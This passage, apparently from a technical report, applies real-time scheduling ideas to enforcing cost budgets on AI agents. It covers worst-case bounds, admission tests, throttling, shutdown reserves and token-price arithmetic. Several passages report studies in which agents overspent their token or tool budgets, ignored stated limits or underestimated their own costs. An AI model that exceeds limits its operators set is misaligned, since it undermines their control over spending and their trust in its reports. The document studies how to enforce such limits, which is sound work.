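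A bound can assume particular programs on the other cores or hold for any programs. *Tight Cache Contention Analysis for WCET Estimation on Multicore Systems* (2025) takes the first approach and calculates how much each of several possible programs on other cores adds to a program's WCET through the shared cache. An experiment on a four-core processor, also in Davis and Cucu-Grosjean's survey, compared the two kinds of bound. Bounds that used information about the other programs were less than 1.5 times the observed times. Bounds that held whatever the other cores were running were 12 times larger.

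Engineers can also reduce the interference itself. Schoeberl's *Design of a Time-predictable Multicore Processor* describes a chip designed so that static analysis can bound its timing. For ordinary chips, Electronic Design's *Don’t Do It* (2026) suggests dividing the cache between programs and, because timing measurements alone are not enough, combining them with static analysis. Aviation guidance on multicore processors asks developers for evidence that a system has enough resources for worst-case execution times, according to Embedded Computing Design's *Designing for Safety and Reliability in Multicore Hard-Real Time Applications*.

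### The admission test

Once each task has a bound, admission control takes only addition. Real-time tasks usually repeat. Let *C* be the longest that one run of a task can take and *T* its period, the time from one run's start to the next. Under earliest-deadline-first scheduling, the processor always works on whichever waiting run has the nearest deadline. A set of tasks then meets every deadline if

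*C*₁/*T*₁ + *C*₂/*T*₂ + … ≤ 1.

Each fraction, called a utilization, is the largest share of the processor its task can need. The test assumes a single processor that can pause one run for another without overhead, tasks that never wait for each other, and deadlines at the end of each period. Each *C* must also be a true upper bound.

To see why the test works, suppose a run misses its deadline at time *d*. Let *s* be the last moment before *d* when the processor was idle or working on a run with a deadline after *d*. From *s* to *d*, it worked without a break on runs that both started and fell due within that interval. A task with period *T* can have at most (*d* − *s*)/*T* such runs, so the runs of all tasks together need at most (*d* − *s*) times the sum of the utilizations. If that sum is no more than 1, the work fits in the interval, and the run could not have missed its deadline.

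| Task | *C* | *T* | *C*/*T* | Total if admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 10 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Second | 3 | 15 | 0.200 | 0.400 |
| Third | 10 | 40 | 0.250 | 0.650 |
| Fourth, longest time | 15 | 40 | 0.375 | 1.025 |
| Fourth, typical time | 8 | 40 | 0.200 | 0.850 |

The first three tasks use at most 65 percent of the processor. The fourth would bring the total to 102.5 percent, so it fails the test. If the designer enters its typical time of 8 instead, the total is 85 percent and the task passes, but with no guarantee that deadlines will be met. If all four tasks start together and every run takes its longest time, the runs due by time 80 need 81 units of work, so at least one is late. The late run could belong to the first or third task instead of the fourth, because they also have deadlines at 80. Designers who admit tasks on typical times need a way to contain overruns,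 such as the scheduling servers and mixed-criticality methods in the next section.

Tasks can also miss their deadlines at low utilization if the other assumptions don't hold. Two tasks that each need 2 units of time in every 10 have a total utilization of 0.4, but if they start together and both must finish within 3 units, the processor has to do 4 units of work in 3 units of time. And if the processor can't pause a run, a task that needs 1 unit in every 4 can miss its deadline while waiting for one that takes 10.

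### How far the comparison with agents holds

An agent's main loop has no natural limit, but its operator can cap the number of steps and the length of each reply. These caps serve as loop bounds. They are in one way more reliable, because the enforcer prevents the agent from exceeding them, whereas a loop bound stated by an engineer may be wrong about the code. But a cap can stop the agent before it has finished.

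Within the caps, the agent chooses its own path. A static analysis tool can often show that a program will never take two expensive branches in the same run, but nobody can rule out that an agent will choose the most expensive permitted tool at every step. The worst case therefore has to include it. If a tool starts another agent, the operator also needs to cap how many levels of agents can be started, just as real-time programmers limit recursion.

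These caps can give a bound for a whole run, though not always a useful one. Take the earlier prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and suppose that the tools are free. The agent starts with 4,000 input tokens and resends its history at each step. Each reply can add up to 2,000 tokens and each tool result another 2,000. With *N* steps, the total input is at most

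4,000*N* + 4,000 × *N*(*N* − 1)/2.

With a cap of 50 steps, that comes to 5.1 million input tokens, or $15.30. The output adds at most $1.50, for a bound of $16.80. If the agent finishes in 12 steps, with replies of 300 tokens and tool results of 500, the run costs about 36 cents, and the bound is 47 times the actual cost. Better analysis would not lower the bound, because the agent could spend $16.80.

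Reserving money for one action at a time avoids tying up $16.80, but it guarantees less than the real-time test, which ensures that every admitted task will finish on time. An enforcer that admits single actions guarantees only that the agent won't overspend, and it may have to refuse the last step of a nearly finished task.

Wilhelm and colleagues describe a processor design that runs a program on fast hardware whose timing is hard to bound, and checks the program's progress at intervals. If the program falls too far behind, the hardware switches to a simple, predictable mode that can still finish in time. An operator with a $2 budget could similarly set aside 50 cents for a service that can do the whole task at that fixed price, and let the agent try with the other $1.50. The task would then get done within the budget, provided that such a service exists and the agent's failed attempt hasn't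 made the task harder.

Static analysis also needs a model of the machine, and for an agent, how good that model can be depends on the resource. On early processors, each instruction took a fixed time listed in the manual. A token price list similarly gives a fixed price per token, apart from uncertainty over cached tokens. The duration of a call is less predictable, because a remote model serves many customers at once and slows down when busy, much as neighboring cores slow a program. For outside tools, there may be no usable model. An agent's provider may also change the service between one call and the next, whereas an aircraft maker can test the same processor that will fly.

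Changes like these also weaken bounds based on past runs. Even when the service stays the same, costs rise during a run as the history grows, and a failed call makes a similar call more likely to follow. A later section examines how well measured token estimators cope with this.

The admission test is the part that applies least well to agents, because it limits a rate and an agent's budget is usually a fixed total. A processor supplies new time continuously, and unused time can't be saved. Money in a fixed budget stays available until it is spent and is not replenished. Even an agent that spends only $1 an hour will exceed a $100 budget after 100 hours. To enforce a fixed total, the enforcer needs the reservation rule from the previous section.

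Some budgets refill, such as a daily allowance, but agents whose average cost fits the allowance can still exceed it on some days. Suppose the allowance is $10 a day, one agent needs up to $4 every day, and another needs up to $14 once a week. Together they average at most $6 a day, but on the day the second agent runs, they could need $18. A scheduler can't spread that cost over the week unless the agent can pause its work or the operator lets unspent money carry over.

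## What should happen when an action costs more than estimated?

In the last section's admission example, a designer could fit a fourth task onto the processor only by entering its typical time of 8 units, although a run could take 15. A long run would then delay tasks that had stayed within the times entered for them. Real-time engineers mainly contain such an overrun by making the overrunning task wait or by dropping less important work to make room for it. Agents can use both methods, but engineers designed them for processor time, which continually becomes available, while the money an agent spends often isn't replaced.

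### Making the task wait

In 1998, Abeni and Buttazzo introduced the constant bandwidth server, a set of rules that holds each task to a fixed share of the processor. Linux includes a version called SCHED_DEADLINE. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Deadline Task Scheduling*, each task has a *runtime*, which is the processor time it may use, and a *period*, which is how often it gets that time. (A third setting, ignored in the examples here, can require the time to arrive before the period ends.) By default, Linux admits a task only if the shares of all admitted tasks, each calculated as runtime divided by period, would total at most 95 percent of the processor. An admitted task can't start copies of itself, since that would undermine the admission test.

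Suppose a task has a runtime of 10 milliseconds and a period of 100 milliseconds. When it first wakes, Linux gives it 10 milliseconds of remaining runtime and a scheduling deadline 100 milliseconds away. As the task runs, Linux subtracts the time it uses. Once the remaining runtime is zero or less, Linux throttles the task, which stops it from running until its scheduling deadline, even if it has work left. At the deadline, Linux adds 10 milliseconds to the remaining runtime and sets the next deadline 100 milliseconds later. A program can also request a signal when it overruns, so it can simplify its work.

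Linux updates a task's remaining runtime only at intervals, so the task can run slightly too long. If a task is allowed 10 milliseconds in every 100 and the updates come every 4 milliseconds, its remaining runtime goes from 10 to 6, then 2, then −2. The task has now run for 12 milliseconds, and Linux throttles it. At the 100-millisecond mark, Linux adds 10 to −2, so the task gets only 8 milliseconds in its second period. Over the two periods it runs for 20 milliseconds, exactly its share.

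The debt can't build up, because Linux lets the task continue only while it has runtime left, and it updates the remaining runtime at least every 4 milliseconds. The task is therefore always less than 4 milliseconds ahead of its share. If Linux ignored the debt and restored the full 10 milliseconds each period, the task could use 12 milliseconds every time, or 72 extra seconds an hour.

Linux cancels the debt of a task that wakes after its scheduling deadline has passed. This does little harm, because the task left the processor free while it slept. Linux also gives a new deadline and a full runtime budget to a task whose leftover runtime is too large for the time remaining. Otherwise, a task that woke 5 milliseconds before its deadline with 8 milliseconds unused would be entitled to more than the whole processor. An optional setting makes throttling less frequent by letting a running task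 use the processor shares of inactive tasks.

These rules solve the fourth task's problem. Its period is 40, and the other three tasks need at most 65 percent of the processor, so Linux's default cap leaves room for a runtime of 12. A run that takes 15 units gets 12 in its first period and the other 3 in the next. The following run needs the typical 8, which brings that period's total to 11, so only the long run is late. The designer should still not set the runtime at the typical 8, because a single 15-unit run would then leave the task 7 units behind, and it would never catch up if every later run took 8.

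### Cutting less important work

Sometimes the task that overruns is one that can't wait. *Mixed Criticality Systems* (Burns and Davis, 2022) traces research on this problem to a 2007 paper by Vestal, of Honeywell Aerospace. Vestal observed that engineers set worst-case execution times more cautiously for more critical tasks, so the same code can have both an ordinary estimate and a pessimistic one. In later research, beginning with Baruah's, if a task runs past its ordinary estimate, the system abandons all the less important work and guarantees only the important tasks, using their pessimistic estimates.

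Take a computer that has to finish three tasks in every 100-millisecond cycle.

| Task | Important? | Ordinary estimate | Pessimistic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight control | Yes | 30 | 60 |
| Navigation | Yes | 20 | 35 |
| Cabin display | No | 40 | None |

The ordinary estimates add up to 90 milliseconds, so all three tasks fit in a normal cycle. The pessimistic estimates add up to 135, so a designer who required every task to fit even in the worst case would have to leave out the display. The switch lets the designer keep it, because the computer cancels the display for any cycle in which flight control is still running after 30 milliseconds. The two important tasks then need at most 95 milliseconds.

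Canceling less important tasks to make up for an overrun works when the important tasks run first. Suppose instead that the display has to refresh early in the cycle, so it runs first and takes 40 milliseconds. Flight control runs next and passes its ordinary estimate at the 70-millisecond mark. Canceling the display now saves no time because it has already run. Flight control may need until the 100-millisecond mark, which leaves no time for navigation. Burns and Davis warn that a system can meet every deadline before and after a switch between operating modes yet miss some during it, so designers have to check the switch separately.

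They also report that most models let a system switch into its emergency mode but not out again. A single long run of flight control could then leave passengers without their display for the rest of the flight. It is also difficult to say how much confidence is gained by raising the pessimistic estimate another 10 percent, although people generally assume that a larger figure is safer. Researchers and safety standards don't agree on what "criticality" means. Burns has argued that the field is really about systems with several estimates for the same quantity, and that "multi-model" would be a better name for them.

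### What this means for agents

An agent's operator can use the same two estimates to protect essential work. Suppose an agent has $10 to write a market report. Collecting the data normally costs $3 but could cost $6, and writing the text normally costs $2 but could cost $3.50. Charts are optional and cost up to $4. The enforcer should allow the charts only if the money left afterward would cover the pessimistic cost of all unfinished essential work. At the start, the charts would leave $6, and the essential work could need $9.50, so the charts have to wait. If data collection costs $3, the charts still have to wait, because they would leave only $3 for writing that could cost $3.50. If writing the text then costs $2, the agent has $5 left and can make the charts.

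Charging an overrun to later work suits an allowance that refills. If the allowance is $10 a day and Monday's last action brings the total to $12, the agent gets $8 on Tuesday. The two days together cost $20, as planned, although the agent exceeded Monday's limit. The rule therefore keeps average spending close to the allowance but doesn't strictly limit spending on either day.

A fixed budget is not replenished, so the excess has to come out of uncommitted money. If there isn't enough, no later saving can bring the total back within the budget.

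If the meter updates while the action is running, the enforcer can act before spending exceeds the reservation. It can stop the action, which wastes what has already been spent, or it can extend the reservation if the extra amount passes the same admission test as a new action. Extending is risky because an action that has used up a $1 reservation may need another 20 cents or another $20, and often nobody knows which. A cap on the number of extensions keeps one action from using up the budget a little at a time.

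Unlike the enforcer, a person can raise the budget, but asking a person is slow. The accounting agent could have spent thousands of dollars before anyone answered, so an agent has to stop spending while it waits. The natural time to ask is between actions. Waiting can add a small cost, because the provider may discard the cached copy of the agent's history and charge full price for it on the next call.

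| Response | Allowance that refills | Fixed sum of money | Irreversible act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the action | Yes, and it may resume next period | Yes, if the charges stop too | Only before the act |
| Charge later work | Yes | Only while uncommitted money lasts | No |
| Drop optional work | Yes | Only if that work has not yet been paid for | Prevents further acts only |
| Ask a person | Yes, if the work can wait | Yes, before the money is spent | Only before the act |

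Little can be done after the fact about an overrun in the last column. If an agent was supposed to email 10 customers and emailed 1,000, sending nothing for the next hundred days does not undo the 990 extra emails.

### When stopping the agent does harm

Throttling a Linux task pauses it, and the task later continues from the same point. A halted agent often can't resume this way. Halting it can leave money withdrawn from one account but not yet paid into another, or a program with half its files converted to a new format. It can also raise costs. If the agent rented a cloud server and was going to shut it down at the end, the server keeps running and adding charges that nobody is monitoring.

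Stopping an agent when it reaches its limit may also lose its work. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) estimates this loss for six reasoning models. The models ran with room for 256,000 tokens, and the study then applied caps of 1,000 to 32,000 tokens retroactively by marking as wrong any answer that had used more. Accuracy fell substantially as the cap tightened, and much faster for some models than for others. Models that reasoned briefly lost less accuracy. The method probably exaggerates the loss, because the models didn't know about the caps and couldn't give a best guess when they reached them.

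A limit can also help an agent finish a task or use fewer tokens. Ye and Tan compared agents with and without limits in 24 exercises in writing crisis announcements. One agent without a limit kept evaluating its draft and never submitted it, while its limited counterpart finished. In a larger test, they had pairs of agents write and check code for 70 programming problems. Limited pairs had 50,000 tokens and three rounds of revision, while unlimited pairs had six rounds and no token cap. The limits cut average use from about 34,600 tokens to 3,500. Limited pairs solved 52.9 percent of the problems and unlimited pairs solved 60 percent. With only 70 problems, that difference could be due to chance or reflect a real loss. Average use was so far below 50,000 tokens that the cap can rarely have stopped a pair. The shorter revision process and the budget messages sent to the limited agents probably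 accounted for most of the reduction.

### A reserve for closing down

To avoid the damage from a sudden stop, the enforcer can hold back enough money for the agent to save its work, undo or complete half-finished changes, and report what it did. Let *F* be the most that closing down could cost after a proposed action. With the earlier symbols, the admission rule becomes

*S* + *R* + *u* + *F* ≤ *B*.

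The enforcer allows a new action only if settled costs, current reservations, the action's cost and the cost of closing down all fit within the budget. If the action fails this test, the agent closes down, and the enforcer lets the closing steps draw on *F*.

*F* changes during a run, partly because the final report becomes more expensive. If a language model writes the report, the agent normally resends its whole history, which grows with each step. In the previous section's 50-step example, a final report of up to 2,000 tokens could cost 5.4 cents after the first step and 64.2 cents after the fiftieth. A fixed reserve of 10 cents would therefore cover the report after a short run but not after a long one. Operators can avoid most of this growth by keeping a short running summary for the final call to read, or by having ordinary software save the files and list the actions taken.

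The cost of repairs depends on what the agent has left unfinished. For each unfinished change, the reserve has to cover either undoing it or completing it, whichever has the lower maximum cost. An agent that has withdrawn money for a transfer might be able to return it for a cent, or it might have to spend $2 to complete the transfer. If a change can't be undone, the enforcer has to reserve enough money to complete it before letting the agent begin.

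Small batches keep this part of the reserve small. If an agent has to convert 500 records and each batch of 50 leaves the database in working order, the reserve needs to cover only one batch. Repairs can fail too. If an attempt costs 5 cents and fails one time in ten, 15 cents pays for three attempts, and all three will fail only once in a thousand cases if the failures are independent. But if the database is down, the second and third attempts will fail for the same reason as the first, so the agent also needs a way to tell a person.

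Existing systems have only rough versions of this reserve. Ye and Tan set aside 10 to 15 percent of a group's budget, but they intend it for coordination and unexpected costs, and a fixed percentage isn't based on how much closing down requires. *BudgetThinker* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lets a model that reaches its token limit write up to 50 more tokens for a final answer, which is enough for a math problem. But these tokens come on top of the limit, so a run with a limit of 500 can exceed it by 10 percent. To keep 500 as a hard limit, the reasoning would have to stop at 450.

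### Contract and anytime algorithms

How much is lost when an agent is cut off also depends on how it organizes its work. Ye and Tan draw on an older distinction between contract algorithms, which are given their computing budget before they start, and anytime algorithms, which can be interrupted at any point. A contract algorithm can plan its spending. With $10 for a market report, it might put $6 into data and $3 into writing, but if someone stops it at $5, there may be no report at all. An anytime algorithm would write a rough report early and keep improving it, so there is always something to hand over, but it may spend money on drafts it later throws away.

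A contract algorithm can be turned into an anytime one by running it repeatedly and doubling the budget each time. Suppose the runs get $1, $2, $4, $8 and so on, and someone interrupts the process just before the $8 run finishes. The process has spent nearly $15, and its best finished result comes from the $4 run. However long the process continues, the last finished run had more than a quarter of all the money spent. This waste comes from not knowing the budget in advance, so an enforcer can avoid it by telling the agent its budget at the start. Doubling also works only if each run can start from scratch, which an agent can't do if it has already sent invoices.

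*BOSS* (2026), a method for math and multiple-choice questions, combines the two approaches. A check before each call enforces a hard token budget that is known from the start, and the method keeps a current answer as it works. At each point it can return that answer, generate another, or use the remaining tokens to compare the answers it has. Once it has a first answer, reaching the limit does little harm because it still has an answer to return. Software agents can get a similar benefit by saving a copy of the program each time it passes its tests.

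### Does telling the agent its budget prevent overruns?

An agent that knows how much of its budget is left could finish in time and never need to be cut off, but the early evidence was discouraging. In *Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini a word problem. The model used 258 tokens with no limit, 86 when asked to use fewer than 50, and 157 when asked to use fewer than 10. Han and colleagues saw the same pattern in other problems and with another model. They think a model given an impossible limit ignores it and returns to its usual length.

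Later models also exceed budgets, even when they see a running total. In *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) gave agents 765 tasks, each with a budget of 50 units and a choice of 20 tools priced at random between 5 and 50 units a call. GPT-4.1 mini stayed within budget on 34.5 percent of tasks when it knew nothing about prices, and on 67.2 percent when it saw the prices and its spending so far. GPT-5 nano, a reasoning model, improved from 24.7 percent to 87.6 percent. The prices were artificial, but they were fixed, so the agents that saw them sometimes overspent despite knowing what each call would cost.

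Training reduces overruns more. Wen and colleagues trained a small model (1.5 billion parameters) on math problems with token limits. They inserted a marker after each eighth of the budget to show the model how much was left, and they penalized answers that were too long far more heavily than answers that were too short. On a set of 500 problems, the model finished within 10,000 tokens 97.2 percent of the time and within 2,000 tokens 79.8 percent, which leaves 14 problems over the looser limit and 101 over the tighter one. If overruns are independent, even the 97.2 percent rate gives about a 50 percent chance of at least one overrun in 25 problems.

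Those runs each produced a single answer, but an agent has to spread a budget over many steps. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two small Qwen3.5 models, of 4 billion and 9 billion parameters. The agents wrote code to carry out everyday requests in simulated apps, and they saw their total and remaining budget at every turn. Before extra training, the larger model stayed within its token budget in fewer than half of its runs. Its compliance was still weak after it was trained to complete tasks with the budget displayed but no penalty for exceeding it.

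Lamb and colleagues then compared ten ways of making the budget affect training. Most of them substantially improved both compliance and the number of tasks solved within budget, including at budgets the agents had not seen in training. No method produced perfect compliance in every case. The trained agents learned to economize on steps. Several made about 1.9 tool calls per step with a budget of 10 steps, against 1.5 or 1.6 with a budget of 32.

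The method with generally the best compliance gave a reward of −1 to any run that went over budget, even if it completed the task. This made failing within the budget better for the agent than succeeding outside it. Agents trained this way solved fewer tasks, falling on average 6 percentage points short of the best result at each budget, compared with 3.3 points for a milder rule that gave overspending runs a reward of zero. Cutting off training runs at the limit did worse still, at 7.6 points. Lamb and colleagues suggest that agents learn from what happens after they overspend, and a cut-off removes that part of the run. An operator who can't allow overspending in use might therefore want to allow it in simulation, so that the agent learns to avoid it.

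A budget message doesn't replace an enforcer, but it can make an enforced limit much less harmful. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Budget Tracker, a component that shows an agent how many tool calls it has used and how many remain. It also tells the agent at the start how to adapt to its remaining budget. With at least 70 percent left, a search agent should try three to five varied queries at a time. Between 10 and 30 percent, it should try a single focused query. Below 10 percent, it should avoid the tool that is running out and admit that it has no answer if it is still unsure.

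In all the tests, outside software stopped the run at the limit, so the results show how well the agents used their budgets, but not whether they would have stayed within them on their own. The gains were largest on programming tasks. With 50 tool calls per task, Gemini 3 Flash resolved 36.8 percent of 500 software problems without the tracker and 55.4 percent with it. Both versions used about 46 calls on average. The agent without the tracker was probably often still working when the software stopped it, while the one with the tracker could submit its solution in time. On a difficult web-search test, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 12.8 percent of answers correct with the tracker and 10 calls per tool, about the same as the 12.6 percent it got without the tracker and with 100 calls per tool, and its costs were 31 percent lower.

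Agents can use such messages well only if they can judge how much the rest of the task will cost, and the same study found that they often underestimate their own consumption. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five leading agents to predict a range for their remaining costs at each step and to warn when they were unlikely to finish. Ability at the task correlated only weakly with skill at this kind of prediction (about 0.35), so an operator can't assume that a more capable agent will give better warnings.

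A system outside the agent can also do the planning. INTENT, which Liu, Tian and colleagues tested with priced tools, simulates the rest of the agent's plan before allowing a call. The simulation treats each tool call as successful, but INTENT divides the tool's price by its estimated chance of success to allow for retries. A 10-unit tool that works half the time counts as 20 units. If the plan looks too expensive, INTENT blocks the call and shows the agent why. In the tests, it never exceeded the budget, and GPT-4.1 mini solved 63.8 percent of the tasks with it, compared with 30.9 percent when the model was only given prices and spending.

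INTENT enforces its hard limit by checking, separately from its forecast, that the next call's fixed price is no more than the money left. The forecast is meant to keep the agent from spending its money on a plan it can't finish. With forecasting, INTENT used about three times as many tokens as the agents that only saw prices and spending. Those tokens didn't count against the 50-unit budget, which covered only tool fees.

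## How well can an agent's costs be known in advance?

INTENT enforced its limit using only the next call's price, and used its forecast for planning. Other agent budgets also need different estimates for enforcement and planning. Enforcing a hard limit requires an upper bound on the cost of the next action, which for a model call usually takes one line of arithmetic. Deciding how large a budget to give a task, or whether to start it, requires a prediction of the whole task's cost, and those predictions are still poor.

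### The bound for one model call

A caller can bound a model call by adding the cost of the input it is about to send to the cost of the longest reply it permits:

*u* = input tokens × input price + maximum output tokens × output price.

*Claude Fable 5.1 pricing* (Kharisma, 2026) lists Anthropic's prices for the model as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. The earlier log summary had 4,000 input tokens and a maximum of 2,000 output tokens. At these prices, the input costs 4 cents and the output costs up to 10 cents, so *u* is 14 cents. If the model stops after 300 output tokens, the call costs 5.5 cents.

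Caching makes it harder to choose which input price to use in an estimate. Suppose an agent resends a history of 200,000 tokens and allows a reply of up to 2,000.

| What the provider does with the history | Price per million | Input cost | Most the call can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds it in the cache | $0.25 | $0.05 | $0.15 |
| Processes it without caching | $10.00 | $2.00 | $2.10 |
| Stores it for five minutes | $12.50 | $2.50 | $2.60 |
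| Stores it for an hour | $20.00 | $4.00 | $4.10 |

If the caller has asked for one-hour storage, the safe bound is $4.10, because the stored copy may be gone and the provider would then charge for storing the whole history again. An agent with $4 left would have to stop, even though the copy is probably still there and the call would then cost at most 15 cents. The caller could lower the bound to $2.10 by not using the cache, but the call would then actually cost about $2. Anthropic adds 10 percent to every token price when the caller requires processing in the United States, which would raise the $4.10 bound to $4.51.

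### How the bound can fail

The formula gives an upper bound only if the token count and the prices are right. Khan's default estimator calculates the token count from the request's length in bytes, which is quick to measure. It can miss text that the provider adds later, such as expanded descriptions of tools. The worst case Khan observed was a request with nested tool schemas (structured descriptions of what each tool accepts), where the true count was 1.88 times the estimate. Khan doubles the estimate for Anthropic's models, which leaves a margin of about 6 percent over that case. A more complicated schema could use up that margin. Khan also simulated the same budget rules in Python with a cruder estimator, and that version overspent with two providers.

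Images can make estimates too high or too low. In one incident from Khan's catalog, a program put a single image into a prompt as text and exceeded the model's capacity 31-fold. A program that sends only a link to an image adds a few dozen bytes to its request, but the provider still charges for processing the image. OpenAI offers a token counter that covers text, images, files and tools, so its customers don't have to estimate the size of a request themselves.

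During a session, the provider could also raise its prices or change how it splits text into tokens. Some charges continue after the call ends, and the formula leaves them out.

If the count is badly wrong, the context window, which is the most text a model can handle at once, still limits what the input can cost. EvoLink, a company that sells access to AI models, gives the window of Claude Fable 5 as 1 million tokens, all at standard prices. A caller that knew nothing about the length of its input could safely reserve $10, the standard price of a full window, though that is far more than a log summary needs.

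### Does hidden reasoning escape the output cap?

In their current documentation, two of the main providers say that the caller's maximum output limits hidden reasoning, which contradicts Khan's reason for excluding reasoning models. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, the maximum covers reasoning and the final answer together, and OpenAI bills both as output. Anthropic's *Adaptive thinking* describes its maximum as a hard cap on thinking and response text combined, and AWS's *Adaptive thinking* gives the same rule for Claude models on Amazon's cloud. For these models, the formula holds with reasoning included. Khan also excludes DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini models, and an operator using those would have to check the equivalent setting.

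The confusion may come from the difference between the number of tokens a model generates and the number the caller receives. OpenAI's Atty explained in *Why was max_tokens changed to max_completion_tokens?* that the two numbers used to be the same. With its first reasoning models, OpenAI began to generate and bill more tokens than it returned, so it renamed the cap to avoid breaking programs that treated the numbers as equal. A program that calculates the bill from the visible answer will get too low a figure, even though the model stays within the cap.

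Khan advises operators to control reasoning mainly through a thinking budget or an effort level, and describes both as caps that the provider enforces. But Anthropic's *Extended thinking* calls the thinking budget a target rather than a strict cap, and its *Steering thinking* calls effort soft guidance. According to *Building with extended thinking*, Anthropic stopped supporting manual thinking budgets starting with Claude Opus 4.7. An enforcer should therefore calculate its bound from the maximum output. That maximum applies to a single request, so a model that reasons between several tool calls needs a new reservation for each request.

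The guarantee requires a large reservation for reasoning models, because a low maximum can stop the model before it answers. The caller then pays for the reasoning but receives no visible text. OpenAI recommends allowing at least 25,000 tokens at first. At Fable 5.1's output price, that means reserving $1.25 for output instead of the 10 cents reserved for the log summary. For requests that compress a long history, OpenAI rejects any maximum below 20,000 tokens. Khan saw reservations of 12 to 40 times the actual cost in work with extended thinking.

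Costs can also rise when the operator changes models without changing the request. AWS warns that a request that ran without thinking on Claude Sonnet 4.6 will produce thinking on Claude Sonnet 5, and incur charges for it, unless the caller explicitly turns thinking off. The output maximum still applies, but the model uses more of it, so more answers may be cut off before they are finished.

### Three ways to estimate the input

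Khan compared the byte-length estimate with an adaptive version, which adjusts the byte-based figure, and with the provider's own token counter.

| Estimator | Over-reservation | Added delay per call |
|---|---|---|
| Byte length with a margin | 6.20 mean, 2.51 median | Negligible |
| Adaptive | 2.11 median | Negligible |
| Provider's token counter | About 1.0 to 1.1 | 0.94 to 1.75 seconds |

The byte-length figures come from 5,190 calls. Their mean is far above their median because a minority of calls reserved much more than they needed. The margin accounts for part of this excess. On one task built around a retry loop, Khan tried margins from 1 to 3, and none of 75 runs exceeded its budget at any setting. Raising the margin from 1 to 3 cut the share of reserved money that the agent spent from 60 to 30 percent. The larger margin didn't help on that task, but it might have on one with complicated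 tool schemas.

By the medians, the adaptive method is only slightly better than byte length. But Khan also reports that agents spent 47.5 percent of what the adaptive method reserved, compared with 25.5 percent for byte length. The reservations were therefore about 2.1 and 3.9 times the amounts spent, so the size of the improvement depends on which calls one compares. The adaptive method never estimated too low in a test of 100 prompts, but this is weak evidence that it can enforce a hard limit, since a method that failed on 3 percent of prompts would pass the same test about one time in twenty.

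The provider's counter measures only input, so its ratio can't apply to whole calls in general. In the log summary, even with an exact input count, the bound is 14 cents for a call that cost 5.5 cents, a ratio of about 2.5. Khan's figure must describe either the input alone or calls whose replies came close to the maximum.

The counter would also add 20 to 37 seconds of delay over 21 calls. An enforcer could avoid most of this by using the byte-length estimate first and requesting an exact count only when the estimate exceeds the remaining budget.

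### The worst case for a whole task

The simplest upper bound on a whole task's token use is the number of permitted steps times the size of the largest possible call. This bound can be far higher than actual use. In *TokenCast*, Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) allowed agents up to 500 calls and 30 million tokens per run. On SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs in open-source programs, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 used a median of 21 calls and about 245,000 tokens per run with one of the two agent programs tested.

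Suppose the model has a window of 1 million tokens, and consider the same run under several worst-case assumptions.

| Basis for the bound | Tokens | Multiple of the median run |
|---|---|---|
| The cap of 30 million tokens | 30 million | 122 |
| 500 calls, with a history that grows by 4,000 tokens a call until the window is full | 375 million | 1,530 |
| 500 calls that each fill the window | 500 million | 2,040 |

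At Fable 5.1's ordinary prices, with up to 65,536 output tokens per call, the last row comes to about $6,300. A median-sized run would cost about $2.55. An operator with $1,000 who reserved enough for the worst case would have to refuse the task, even though $1,000 could probably pay for it hundreds of times over.

Allowing for the gradual growth of the history barely tightens the bound, because the history fills the window halfway through the 500 calls. Capping the run at 50 calls, as in the earlier example, tightens it more, to about 21 times the median run.

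Anthropic's task budgets feature gives a model a token target for a whole task and shows it a running countdown. According to the technology site All Things How, the target is advisory and the model can exceed it, so it isn't an upper bound.

### Asking the agent for an estimate

An agent's cost varies widely between runs of the same task, so past runs are an unreliable guide to the cost of the next one. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, with four runs of each task. The most expensive of the four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. At the extreme, one run used 30 times as many tokens as another run of the same task. These figures probably understate the full range, because each task had only four runs.

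Much of the difficulty comes from the files and test results that the agent reads as it works and then resends with its history. Bai and colleagues found that, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, rereading cached input was the largest expense in every phase of the work, even at the discounted price. In more expensive runs, the agent also viewed and edited the same files repeatedly more often. But success rates rose only slightly from the cheapest run to the next cheapest and then leveled off.

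Human judgments of difficulty only weakly predict an agent's token use. Experts had estimated how long a developer would need for each task, and the rank correlation between their estimates and token use was 0.32. About one in nine tasks they estimated at over an hour used fewer tokens than the average task they estimated at under 15 minutes.

Bai and colleagues also had the agents predict their own token use. An agent could explore the code and run existing tests before predicting, but it could not attempt the repair. The highest correlation between predicted and actual use was 0.39, so even the best set of predictions accounted for only about 15 percent of the variation. All eight models tended to underestimate their use, especially of input tokens. Multiplying every prediction by the same factor would not correct the underestimates, because the predictions stayed in a narrow range while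 actual use grew into the millions.

The instructions included a worked example of an estimate, which could have biased the predictions toward its figure, but removing the example made the predictions worse. Most models then failed to follow the instructions consistently, and the predictions of the two that did, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, had correlations of only 0.12 to 0.21.

The predictions also used tokens. GPT-5.2's prediction cost less than 6 percent as much as the task, Claude Sonnet 4.5's cost 32 percent as much, and those of two older Claude models cost more than twice as much as the task. The most expensive predictions were not the most accurate, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best correlation. An operator has to pay for such an estimate out of the budget and can use it at most to flag tasks that look unusually expensive.

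### Updating the forecast during the run

The models in that study all date from 2025. Ouyang and colleagues used newer ones, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and found that agents were still overconfident. They asked agents for ranges that should contain the actual token use 90 percent of the time, but the ranges given before starting a task contained it 52.7 percent of the time.

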